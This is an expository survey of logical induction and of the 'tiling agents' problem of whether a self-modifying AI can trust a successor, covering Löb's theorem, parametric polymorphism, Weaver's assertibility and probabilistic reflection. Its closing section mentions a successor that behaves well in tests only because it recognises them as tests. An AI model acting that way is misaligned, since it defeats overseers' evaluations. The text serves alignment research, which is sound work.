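Abram Demski's 2012 proposal produces definite numbers. A process draws sentences at random, with shorter ones more likely, and continues forever. It keeps each sentence that is consistent with PA together with the sentences already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process keeps it. Theorems get probability 1, because the process never keeps their negations. An independent sentence gets a probability between 0 and 1, because either it or its negation might be drawn first. For example,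 if an independent sentence A is twice as likely to be drawn as ¬A, and we ignore all other sentences, then A has probability ⅔.

The process resembles Visser's modified version of Bernardi and Montagna's system, except that sentences arrive at random and need no proof. The process has the same drawback as Visser's version, so a program can only approximate the probabilities and has to undo earlier choices when it finds a contradiction.

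Garrabrant and colleagues agree that Demski's algorithm is coherent in the limit, but they want probabilities that become reasonable before proofs are found. Suppose a slow program will eventually output a single number. A method could assign 100% probability to both "it outputs 0" and "it outputs 1" until the program stops, then correct itself, and still be coherent in the limit. A sensible reasoner would notice much earlier that the two sentences can't both be true.

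### Sentences as shares

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that assigns the sentence a probability of 0.7 will buy or sell shares at 70 cents.

Each day the reasoner publishes new probabilities, while a list of proved theorems grows. For Peano arithmetic (PA), the list on day n could contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner's task is to assign good probabilities to sentences that aren't yet on the list.

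Traders bet against these prices. On day n, a trader computes a strategy that specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at any given prices. This computation must run in polynomial time, meaning it takes at most some fixed polynomial in n steps, such as n³. The trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in an order.

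Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of one day's orders:

| Sentence | Price | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 90 cents | Buy 4 shares |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 5 cents | Sell 3 shares |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | Sell 1 share |

The trader pays $3.60 for the first order and receives 15 cents and 98 cents for the others, so the trade costs $2.47. Until the list includes 1 + 1 = 2, we have to allow that it might be false. In the worst case, the four shares the trader bought are worthless and it owes $4 on the shares it sold, so it is down $6.47. Once 1 + 1 = 2 is on the list, the four shares are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on three of the shares it sold. It is then ahead by 53 cents if Goldbach's conjecture is true and by $1.53 if it is false.

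If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat these orders every day and its winnings would grow without limit. On any given day, an assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences is allowed if it obeys propositional logic and makes everything on that day's list true. Each allowed assignment gives the trader's holdings a value. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

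The lower limit excludes strategies that risk unlimited losses. A trader might buy 10 shares and sell them at a profit, then do the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. Its profits and possible losses are both unlimited, so it doesn't count as exploiting the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose Con(PA) costs 20 cents and ¬Con(PA) costs 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth $10, because exactly one of the two sentences is true. Prices therefore have to be consistent with each other even for independent sentences.

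A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if a program can compute it and no polynomial-time trader exploits it. This condition is weaker than the one in the usual betting argument for the laws of probability, which allows the opponent to know every logical fact. A bookmaker who knows a digit of π can still win money from a logical inductor, but no efficient method can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount.

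### How the prices are set

We have to set prices that account for the traders' orders, but the orders depend on the prices. With a single trader, we can solve this by finding prices that its orders would leave unchanged.

Suppose there is one sentence, and at price p the trader buys 0.6 − p shares, where a negative number means selling. Adding the number of shares to the price, then cutting the result off at 0 and 1, leaves the price unchanged only if p = 0.6, when the trader buys nothing. If the trader always buys one share, the only price left unchanged is $1, so the trader pays a dollar for a share that can never be worth more than that.

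With several sentences, the list of prices is a point in a cube with one dimension per sentence, and the adjustment maps each point of the cube to a point in the cube. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that if this map is continuous, it leaves at least one point unmoved. At that point, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit however the sentences turn out. Without continuity, there may be no such point. For example, a trader that bought a share below 50 cents and sold one at 50 cents or above could profit at any price, depending on how the sentence turned out.

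The unchanged prices may not be fractions that a program can write down exactly, so the program searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the trader can gain no more than 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. Over all days, these gains add up to less than $1.

To deal with every polynomial-time trader at once, Garrabrant and colleagues combine them into one:

1. List all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. Stop any program that exceeds its limit, and ignore output that isn't a valid strategy. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list.
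2. For each trader and each whole number b, make a copy that scales down its orders whenever they might bring its total loss above b dollars.
3. Let trader number k start on day k, and multiply the orders of its copy with budget b by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ.
4. Add up all the orders, and choose prices against the total.

The combined trader can never lose more than $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, one of its budgeted copies could too. The combined trader receives a small fixed fraction of that copy's winnings, so it would also win without limit. But the prices keep its winnings below $1, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

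### Refuted sentences

The price of every sentence approaches a limit. Otherwise it would keep rising above some value and falling below a lower one, and a trader could profit by repeatedly buying a share at the low price and selling it at the high one. These limits obey the laws of probability. In particular, the price of A approaches 1 if PA proves A, and 0 if PA proves ¬A. If the price of a refuted sentence stayed near 20 cents, a trader could wait for the refutation to reach the list and then profit by selling a share every day.

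A logical inductor that assigned P a probability of exactly 1 would therefore still give up P after a proof of ¬P, assuming PA is consistent. Unlike the reasoner that started with odds of zero, it doesn't have to revise its probabilities by multiplying odds.

The next theorem applies to any sequence of sentences A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on that a polynomial-time program can write down. If PA refutes all of them, the price of Aₙ on day n approaches 0 as n grows. This holds however long the refutations are, so the price can fall before a refutation arrives. If PA proves all of them, this price approaches 1.

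For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though PA can't prove that it always does. PA can prove each case with a proof that traces the program's run, but that run may take far more than n days for input n. For large enough n, a logical inductor still prices "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" near $1 by day n. If such prices kept dipping to 90 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for its proof, gain 10 cents, and repeat. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of his earlier ones.

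The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" also eventually add up to about $1, even while the reasoner can't tell which is true. Limiting behavior alone doesn't guarantee this approximate coherence.

A trader can compute the nth digit of π in polynomial time, so the theorem uses digits at positions that grow much faster than n. The price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents if no efficient method, even one that consults the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence of these digits in which the frequency of 7s differs from 10%. If the price stayed near 90 cents, a trader could make money by selling.

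### Consistency and other independent sentences

The limiting price of A is below 1 if PA doesn't prove A, and above 0 if PA doesn't refute A. So the limiting price of an independent sentence is strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose the price of a sentence independent of PA approached 0. A trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on a share when the price fell to 50 cents, then 25 cents on another when it fell to 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than its dollar but would collect an unlimited number of shares. PA's theorems can never rule out that the sentence is true, so the shares might all pay out, and the trader would exploit the market.

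The limit also depends on how simple the sentence is. If PA doesn't refute A, then A's limiting probability is at least C/2ᵏ, where k is roughly the length of the shortest program that writes out A, and C is a positive constant, the same for every sentence.

Assuming that PA is sound, Con(PA) is independent of PA, so a logical inductor never becomes certain of it and therefore fails Gaifman's condition. But it does come to trust PA for proofs up to any length specified in advance. For any computable function f, such as f(n) = 10^(10ⁿ), the price on day n of "no PA proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. PA proves each of these sentences by calculation, so the theorem about sequences applies.

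A reasoner could match this result by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. Logical inductors do better than this with inconsistent theories. If a polynomial-time program can list descriptions of inconsistent theories T₁, T₂ and so on, the probability a logical inductor assigns to "Tₙ is inconsistent" on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradiction in Tₙ is far too long to have been found by then.

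Once a reasoner has proved P in PA, the probability it assigns on day n to "PA has a proof of ¬P with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 0, for the same reason as before. Without the limit on length, the statement is equivalent in PA to ¬Con(PA), because a proof of ¬P would combine with the proof of P to give a contradiction. Its probability therefore approaches a value above 0. The reasoner stops expecting a proof of ¬P of any length it can specify, but it never entirely rules one out.

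The same theorem covers a logical inductor whose list of theorems comes from PA + ¬Con(PA). The probability it assigns to "PA proves 0 = 1" approaches 1, while the probability it assigns to such a proof existing within f(n) symbols approaches 0 as n grows.

### Trusting later prices

A logical inductor also has beliefs about its own future prices, because PA can describe the program that computes them. Let f be a function with f(n) > n that can be computed in time polynomial in f(n). For any sequence of sentences A₁, A₂, … that a polynomial-time program can write down, the gap between the price of Aₙ on day n and the reasoner's day-n estimate of its price on day f(n) approaches zero as n grows. The reasoner should therefore raise a price today if it expects to raise it tomorrow.

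A stronger theorem describes when the reasoner will defer to its later self. For a threshold c and a small margin δ, let w be 0 if the price of Aₙ on day f(n) is at most c, 1 if it is above c + δ, and rise linearly in between. Let v equal w if Aₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then on day n, the reasoner's expected value of v is at least c times its expected value of w, apart from a possible shortfall that shrinks to zero as n grows.

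Suppose c is 0.95 and the expected value of w is 0.2, which roughly means that the reasoner sees a 20% chance that it will later consider Aₙ more than 95% likely. It must then assign a probability of at least about 0.19 to the case where this happens and Aₙ is also true. Dividing 0.19 by 0.2 gives 0.95, so the reasoner already considers Aₙ at least about 95% likely, given that it will later be more than 95% sure of it.

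This resembles the reflection principle, Prov(P) → P, but it is a weaker form of trust. Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the inequality is approximate and concerns prices that can be wrong. Paul Christiano's probabilistic reflection principle also avoids the paradoxes by being approximate.

### "This sentence has a price below one half"

For each day n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence Yₙ that PA proves equivalent to "the price of Yₙ on day n is below 50 cents". A trader should buy Yₙ if that price is below 50 cents, since the sentence is then true, and sell otherwise, since it is then false.

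A logical inductor's price for Yₙ on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. It gets so close that no efficient trader can reliably tell whether it is slightly above or below. After day n, anyone with enough computing power can calculate that day's exact price and settle the question, and the price of Yₙ then moves towards $1 or $0.

The earlier argument that no program can be omniscient about arithmetic used a very similar sentence. In that argument, the program's answer was final, so the program had to give the sentence probability 0 or 1 straight away. A logical inductor's probabilities have to be right only in the limit.

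If we replace 50 cents with 80 cents, the price on day n approaches 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest imagining that a friend with a precise brain scanner asks how likely it is that you will give this very claim a probability below 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow. If you become confident that you will, that confidence is a reason to doubt the claim, and if you become confident that you won't, that is a reason to believe it. You should end up so close to 80% that you can't predict which side of it the scanner will show.

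These sentences are also why w has to rise gradually in the theorem about later prices. Suppose the reasoner learns that its later price for such a sentence will be at least 50 cents. The sentence is then false, so the reasoner should give it a probability of 0 and disagree with its later self. The theorem would therefore be false with a sharp threshold. If the reasoner learns only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it can reasonably give the sentence a probability of about ½.

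### What if the list contradicts itself?

All these results assume that PA is consistent. If it weren't, the list would eventually contradict itself, and no assignment of "true" and "false" would make everything on it true. From that day on, a trader's holdings could not be valued, so no trader would count as exploiting the market, whatever the later prices were. The criterion therefore wouldn't constrain what a reasoner with correct proofs of both P and ¬P should believe.

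An online post, *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, ran into this problem from another direction. The theorems about trust cover prices on later days that a program can name. The post asked whether some logical inductor over PA also trusts its limiting prices. This would require two things for every sentence A:

1. PA proves that the price of A approaches a limit between 0 and 1.
2. The reasoner's expected value for that limit approaches the limit itself.

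The ordinary proof that prices converge doesn't work inside PA, because it assumes that PA is consistent. We can meet the first condition by having the program set every price to 0 forever if the list ever contradicts itself. If PA is consistent, this never happens. But PA can now prove that the limits exist, because they exist whether or not the list contradicts itself.

The second condition then fails for the sentence 0 = 0, whose price approaches 1. PA proves that the limiting price of 0 = 0 is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. If the limiting price of Con(PA) is 0.9, the expected limiting price of 0 = 0 also approaches 0.9, so the reasoner is certain of 0 = 0 but thinks it might end up certain that 0 = 0 is false.

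The post suggested starting with an inductor that applies Bernardi and Montagna's rule to the list, adding a sentence only if it is propositionally consistent with everything already there. A reply described a variant that leaves the list alone until a contradiction appears, then goes back to the last consistent version. At each later step, it adds the first sentence in alphabetical order that is consistent with the list so far, whether or not PA proves it.

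If PA is consistent, this list is the same as before. If PA is inconsistent, the list grows into a complete set of sentences that is consistent in propositional logic. PA can prove that one of these cases holds, so it can prove that the prices converge. A reasoner that had put P on its list before the contradiction would keep P and reject ¬P, as it would under Bernardi and Montagna's rule. But the sentences added afterwards would be arbitrary and could violate predicate logic.

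The reply also argued for the second condition, but its author later marked a key step as false. Since the prices converge, there is some day after which the price stays within, say, 0.01 of the limit. The argument needed PA to prove, for each of all but finitely many days, that the price on that day is this close to the limit. PA proves that a late enough day exists, but this doesn't mean that PA can prove of any particular day that it is late enough. The author found a modified argument that worked for PA + ¬Con(PA), and thought it suggested that the construction was broken.

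An earlier idea was to freeze the prices when a contradiction appears. If PA is inconsistent, the limiting price is then the price on the day the contradiction appears. But the theorems about trusting later prices require a computable function that gives that day, and the reasoner expects a contradiction to appear later than any such function would give.

The self-repairing list provides a consistent set of beliefs and a proof in PA that the prices converge, but the discussion didn't show that the reasoner can trust the values they converge to.

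### How much does this help on any given day?

Nearly all the theorems concern what happens as n grows without limit, and most give no useful indication of how long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this is partly unavoidable. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence A and margin ε, a day after which the price of A stays above 1 − ε if A is a theorem. We could then decide whether PA proves A by running two searches side by side:

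1. Look for a proof of A. If one turns up, A is a theorem.
2. For each of the margins ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, look for a day after the program's deadline on which the price of A is still no higher than 1 minus the margin. If one turns up, A isn't a theorem.

If A isn't a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. One of the two searches would therefore always finish and show whether PA proves A, which is impossible because no procedure can decide which sentences PA proves. The same argument applies to any computable method whose probabilities approach 1 for theorems and converge to a value below 1 for all other sentences.

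There is still a numerical limit on how badly the algorithm can do. Since the combined trader can't gain more than $1 or lose more than $2, the copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars can never win more than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For trader 10 with a budget of $1, the limit is $6,144. If that trader makes 10 cents each time it catches a certain kind of mistake, it can do so at most 61,440 times. For trader 100 with the same budget, the limit is about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars, which offers very little protection. How soon the reasoner learns a pattern therefore depends heavily on where the trader that looks for it appears on the list.

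A logical inductor's early probabilities can be arbitrary, because if we change its probabilities on finitely many days, the result is still a logical inductor. We could set every probability to 0 on day 23, or for the first billion years. The criterion therefore doesn't determine how confident someone should be in Goldbach's conjecture tonight, or whether million-to-one odds for P were reasonable. The particular algorithm does produce definite probabilities each day, but the early ones depend on the order in which we happened to list the traders.

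The amount of computation the algorithm needs is another obstacle. Each day it has to run more traders, check every relevant assignment of truth values, and search for suitable prices by trial and error. The reasoner setting the prices isn't bound by the polynomial time limit that applies to the traders. Allowing only faster traders reduces the computation but makes the market worse at noticing patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. It also can't concentrate on the one sentence that matters for a decision.

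"Logical Induction" defends its criterion on the grounds that so much follows from it. The criterion was designed to be computable and hard to exploit, and the other properties in the table, apart from Gaifman's condition, turned out to be consequences. That makes it a good account of how to reason about unproved statements in the long run, though not a method anyone could use in practice.

More recent work still treats logical induction mainly as a theoretical tool. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, considers agents that can inspect each other's programs and cooperate only if they find a proof that the other will cooperate. An agent that can do only a limited search has either found the proof or hasn't. The paper suggests that a logical inductor could instead estimate, while the search continues, how likely the other agent is to cooperate.

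Logical induction assumes that every theorem on its list is correct, which is a problem for a reasoner that receives a surprising proof. If a faulty checker puts ¬P on the list, the probability of P goes to 0, and the reasoner has no way to conclude that the checker made a mistake. The reasoner could instead record only that "the checker accepted a proof of ¬P", using a new symbol that PA's axioms don't mention. Logical inductors can also learn from such observations, so the probability of ¬P could depend on how often the checker had been right before. But this reasoner would need some other source of theorems that it didn't question, or its probabilities would have nothing to converge to.

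## Can an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does?

A reasoner that relies on an automatic checker accepts conclusions whose proofs it hasn't examined. An agent that builds a successor must also trust proofs that nobody has found yet, because the successor will act on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in a 2013 draft, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Their "tiling" agents approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve others in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. A rewritten version of the agent also counts as a successor, so the problem includes self-modification.

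### The step that Löb's theorem blocks

Suppose a machine, M1, must never cause a certain disaster. It does something only if it has proved in PA that no disaster will follow. (Assume that PA can describe the machine's surroundings as a computation.) M1 is considering whether to build M2, a faster machine that follows the same rule. For any action b, let Safe(b) be the sentence "if M2 does b, no disaster follows". M1 might reason like this:

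1. M2 does b only if it has found a PA proof of Safe(b). M1 knows this from M2's program.
2. So if M2 does b, Prov(Safe(b)) is true.
3. If Prov(Safe(b)) is true, so is Safe(b).
4. So if M2 does b, no disaster follows.
5. The same holds for everything M2 might do, so it is safe to build M2.

Line 3 is the reflection principle for Safe(b). By Löb's theorem, PA proves it only if PA already proves Safe(b), and then M1 doesn't need to rely on M2's reasoning. M1 can't set the other actions aside by proving that PA has no proof that they are safe, because PA would then prove its own consistency. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, applies even if M2 is an exact copy of M1. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes it as preventing an agent from justifying even obviously safe changes to itself.

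If M2 showed M1 each proof before acting, M1 could check the proof and accept its conclusion by explicit reflection, but it would then have to review everything M2 did. M1 could also approve M2 in advance if M2 used only proofs below a fixed length, since PA can rule out a false conclusion for each possible proof separately. The obvious method is to go through every text below that length, which would take far longer than any proof M2 could write.

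*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) repeats a requirement from the 2013 draft, called the Vingean principle, that a theory of trust has to allow for a successor whose actions its maker can't predict. M1 wants a faster machine to find proofs M1 hasn't found, so M1 needs a general reason to trust those proofs.

### Each successor must use a weaker system

M1 can complete line 3 if M2 uses a weaker system. Suppose Safe(b) is always a Π1 sentence, of the form "there is no disaster at any later step". PA₁ is PA with Con(PA) added, and PA₂ is PA₁ with Con(PA₁) added.

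| Machine | Acts on proofs in | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | PA₂ | M2, because PA₂ proves that PA₁'s Π1 theorems are true |
| M2 | PA₁ | M3, because PA₁ proves that PA's Π1 theorems are true |
| M3 | PA | Only a machine that uses something weaker than PA |

M1 doesn't need information about M3 to build M2. Building M3 is one of M2's actions, so M2 needs a PA₁ proof that building M3 is safe, and M1 has already established that such proofs are reliable. M3 could then build a machine that uses only the first thousand axioms of PA, because PA proves the reflection principle for each finite set of its axioms.

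The later machines can do less, though they aren't more dangerous. Suppose an action is safe unless a certain search finds a contradiction in PA. M1 and M2 can prove that the action is safe, because Con(PA) is among their axioms. M3 can't, so it will never take the action, however fast it is.

A stronger starting system only postpones the problem. A machine that starts with PA₁₀₀ can have a hundred generations of descendants before they reach PA. A machine that starts with PA^ω can give its successor any system in the tower, but its choice fixes how many generations can follow. Systems further up the tower let the machines delay this choice, but the generations still run out because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, as in Gentzen's consistency proof.

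Two machines can't avoid the problem by verifying each other. If M1's system proves that M2's Π1 theorems are true, and M2's system proves that M1's is consistent, then M1's system proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.

Feferman's self-correcting system seems to offer a way out. Suppose M2 acts only on proofs that pass Feferman's test, which requires that the axioms of PA be consistent up to the largest one in the proof. If a proof of Safe(b) passed the test but Safe(b) were false, the negation of Safe(b) would be a true Σ1 sentence. Feferman's system would accept that negation too, and therefore 0 = 1, but PA proves that the system never accepts 0 = 1. So M1 can prove in PA that any Π1 sentence with a proof that passes the test is true.

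M2 can't follow this rule, because no finite check can confirm that a proof passes. M2 could instead look for a PA proof that the axioms in question are consistent, and one always exists. But then M1 would have to trust that proof, which brings back line 3.

### A number that falls with each generation

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents, each of which can justify building the next. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) notes that no agent in these sequences falls below a fixed level of deductive power.

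Benya Fallenstein's approach, called parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same system. We add to PA a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, along with axioms stating that if κ is above 0 and this system proves a sentence about κ, then the sentence is true of κ − 1. An agent does something only if it can prove that no disaster will happen within κ steps. M1 can now reason about M2:

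1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is above 0 and M2 does b, the system proves that if M2 does b, no disaster happens in the κ steps that follow.
3. By the new axioms, no disaster happens in the κ − 1 steps that follow.
4. M1 can check that the one step it needs to build M2 is harmless. Adding this step gives κ steps without a disaster.

If PA's axioms are true, the new axioms are true whatever ordinary number κ stands for. They have no effect when κ is 0. If they are true when κ is 5, then everything the system proves is true when κ is 5, which is what the axioms require when κ is 6. The same reasoning works from any number to the next, so anyone who accepts that PA is sound can conclude that these agents never cause a disaster.

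The agents can't reach this conclusion themselves. They can't even prove that κ is above 0, because all of the system's axioms are true when κ is 0. We could add "κ is above 0" as an axiom, but the other axioms wouldn't cover proofs in the resulting stronger system.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* gets a similar result by counting steps in a game. A program X hands control to another, Y, only if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X can approve itself, since nothing loses in fewer steps than itself. If PA is sound, X never loses. Its first step only hands over control, so X can't lose in one step. Then Y can't lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two, and so on. But this argument uses the soundness of PA, which X hasn't proved.

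*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) returns to this game and proposes that a program should prove that there will be proofs of safety in the future, instead of proving safety directly. This avoids line 3 by changing what the agent needs before it can act, though the post describes the solution as brittle.

### Weaver's assertibility

Weaver considers a simple version of this change, in which an agent may act on a proof that PA proves A whenever it could act on a proof of A. This helps if an assistant reports that it has proved A. It doesn't help if the agent proves "A is true or PA proves A" but can't prove either half. Either half should be enough for the agent to act, but the rule requires a proof of one of them.

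The agent might also prove that, for every n, PA proves A(n), without being able to prove "A(n) for every n". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some system could always go from the first statement to the second. Weaver answers that no consistent system with recognisable axioms that contains PA can, because it would prove its own consistency. PA, for example, proves that, for every n, it can prove that n doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1, so taking this step would let it prove that no n codes such a proof.

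Weaver therefore adds a symbol □ to the language, where □A means that A is assertible, or that there is a perfect rational justification for it. The important axioms are:

- **Capture:** if A, then □A.
- **Modus ponens:** if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- **Generality:** if □A(n) for every n, then □("A(n) for every n"), and the reverse.

The system doesn't include release, the principle that □A implies A. It also uses intuitionistic logic for sentences containing □, so it doesn't assume that every sentence is either assertible or not assertible.

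A sentence L equivalent to ¬□L, "L is not assertible", shows why release is missing. If L is true, capture gives □L, but L also implies ¬□L, so L is false. With release, □L would imply L, so we could also derive ¬□L. But ¬□L is equivalent to L, which we have just shown to be false. Without release, we can't derive ¬□L in this way, so this contradiction doesn't follow.

Weaver's system proves that all of its own theorems are assertible. He adds a "box rule", under which □A permits any action that A permits. The agent can derive □A from either half of "A is true or the system proves A", so it can now act. The generality axiom handles the other example in the same way.

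The box rule is safe only if the original axioms are sound. Weaver considers PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent if PA is. With □ added, this theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, so every sentence is assertible. A reasoner that believes its own axioms are inconsistent does no harm while it waits for actual proofs, but the box rule would permit it to take any action.

The box rule lets M1 act on M2's results, but not authorize M2 to act on its own. To allow that, Weaver also uses numbers that fall with each generation. M1 must prove that its goal is assertible κ₁ times over, where "twice over" means that it is assertible that the goal is assertible. M2 must prove that the goal is assertible κ₂ times over, where κ₂ is one less than κ₁. M1 can show that anything M2 proves is assertible, which adds one □ and brings the total to κ₁.

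The sequence of machines never ends, so the numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … would have to keep decreasing forever, which is impossible for ordinary natural numbers. Any finite part of the sequence is possible if κ₁ is large enough, so the axioms are consistent if the system they extend is. But they are true only in models with nonstandard numbers. Weaver thinks the problem probably has no standard solution unless we fundamentally change it.

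In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) argues that the obstacle also affects the usual logics of knowledge. People can understand sentences such as "if I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", so Ahrenbach thinks a logic of human knowledge should include them. Adding such sentences to Hintikka's logic makes it satisfy the conditions for Löb's theorem. The logic also assumes that whatever the agent knows is true, so it implies that the agent knows every sentence.

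Ahrenbach is reluctant to give up the principle that knowledge must be true. Another option is to drop the principle that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. Dropping it might suit a theory of human knowledge, but it wouldn't help M1, because the corresponding principle for proofs, Formalised checking, is a theorem of PA.

### Probabilities that describe themselves

Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent language containing arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences, since it could then express the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that a language can come close to doing so with probabilities. They developed the result at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

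Let P assign a probability to every sentence of a language that has a symbol for P itself. Their reflection principle states that for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

For example, an agent that gives A a probability of exactly 0.7 must be certain that this probability is between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001. It doesn't have to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

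This small gap is enough to avoid the liar paradox. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "P(L) < 1".

1. Suppose P(L) is below 1. Choose a rational number b between P(L) and 1. By the principle, the agent is certain that P(L) is below b, so it is certain that P(L) is below 1. That is what L states, so P(L) is 1, which contradicts our assumption.
2. So P(L) is 1. By the principle, the agent is certain that P(L) is above 0.99, above 0.999, and so on. It is also certain of L, so it is certain that P(L) is below 1.

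The beliefs in line 2 are consistent if the agent thinks that P(L) is below 1 by less than any ordinary fraction. If the principle required the agent to know the exact value of P(L), the agent would have to be certain that P(L) is 1, which contradicts its certainty that P(L) is below 1. Even under the approximate principle, though, the agent is certain of a false sentence, since P(L) is 1 and L is therefore false.

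Suppose an agent M1 and its successor M2 both assign probabilities using P, and M2 takes action b only if P(Safe(b)) is above 0.99. If P(Safe(b)) were below 0.99, M1 would be certain of this and therefore certain that M2 won't take b. So if M1 thinks there is any chance that M2 will take b, M1 must consider b at least 99% likely to be safe, which means it never expects M2 to be overconfident.

But M1 can trust M2 in this way only because it already knows M2's probabilities almost exactly. P also gives every theorem of PA probability 1, so no program can compute it. The principle doesn't explain why a real machine should trust a successor that has thought for longer. Logical inductors come closer, since they are computable and eventually defer to their own later probabilities.

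### Agents that don't need a proof

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. Demski and colleagues tried to show this for agents that maximize expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They define trust to mean that one agent doesn't prefer to modify the other.

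Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. In the simplest version, the agent decides at the start what to do in every situation. It has no reason to modify itself, but it also never has to trust a later decision. In the more interesting version, the agent makes each choice when it arises.

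Suppose a robot could rewire itself today so that it will press a green button tomorrow. The proof compares this with only pretending to rewire itself:

1. Rewiring is exactly as good as pretending would be if the robot were going to press green tomorrow anyway.
2. Pressing green can't be better than pressing the best button.
3. The robot expects to press the best button tomorrow, because it knows that it will still use the same decision rule.
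4. So the best action that leaves its wiring alone is at least as good as rewiring.

The robot doesn't need to know which button it will press tomorrow, so this result satisfies the Vingean principle. But it depends on strong assumptions. Line 1 assumes that nobody rewards or punishes the robot for its wiring rather than its actions. Line 3 assumes that the robot knows or overestimates how good tomorrow's choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

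They also have to exclude cases where the robot fails to coordinate with itself. Suppose it gets $10 if it presses green on both of two occasions, $5 if it presses red on both, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one too, even though it would get more by pressing green both times, so it might have good reason to rewire itself.

Demski and colleagues want to base the result for a bounded agent on logical induction. But a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, and an updateless agent bases its decisions on what it would have wanted at the start. They conjecture that extra conditions on the probabilities would solve this, but they haven't proved it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an online manuscript, claims to replace the chess assumption with one that allows an error whose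 average shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

A second paper by Demski, *Communication & Trust*, drops a different simplification, the first paper's assumption that rewiring is a separate kind of action that always works. In the new model, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski describes this as an incremental improvement in his *Understanding Trust project update* (2026).

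### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Mathematicians routinely rely on one another's theorems without proving that their colleagues reason soundly. They consider the colleague's record, whether others have checked the proof, and how surprising the result is. Engineers likewise test a new program and compare it with the old one. If people can manage without a soundness proof, it is hard to see why a machine should need one before building its successor.

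A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* adds that almost any learning is self-modification, so existing programs modify themselves constantly. Most of them change what they have learned but not how they learn. In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's 2024 call for people to work on tiling, another commenter prefers research on systems that keep some top level fixed and improve everything below it. Such a system wouldn't have to approve a change to the standard it uses to approve changes.

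The usual reply is that small doubts add up. Suppose each self-modification has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting the agent's goals. The original goals then have a 99% chance of surviving ten modifications, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. A successor with the wrong goals also has no reason to restore the old ones. Human mathematicians don't face this problem, because they can retract a theorem and carry on as before.

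This is a good argument for checking each modification carefully, perhaps by proof. It is a weaker one for requiring a proof that PA is sound, because doubt about PA's soundness doesn't grow with each generation. If PA is sound, its proofs are reliable in every generation. Someone who thinks there is a one in a million chance that PA is unsound takes that risk once, whether the machine has one successor or a billion.

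MATS's research profile *Abram Demski* gives a better reason not to rely on testing alone. Intelligent agents can break patterns that otherwise hold reliably, so it is harder to generalize from observing them. For example, a successor might behave well in a thousand tests because it recognised them as tests. M1 would then need some understanding of how M2 makes decisions, as well as a record of its behaviour.

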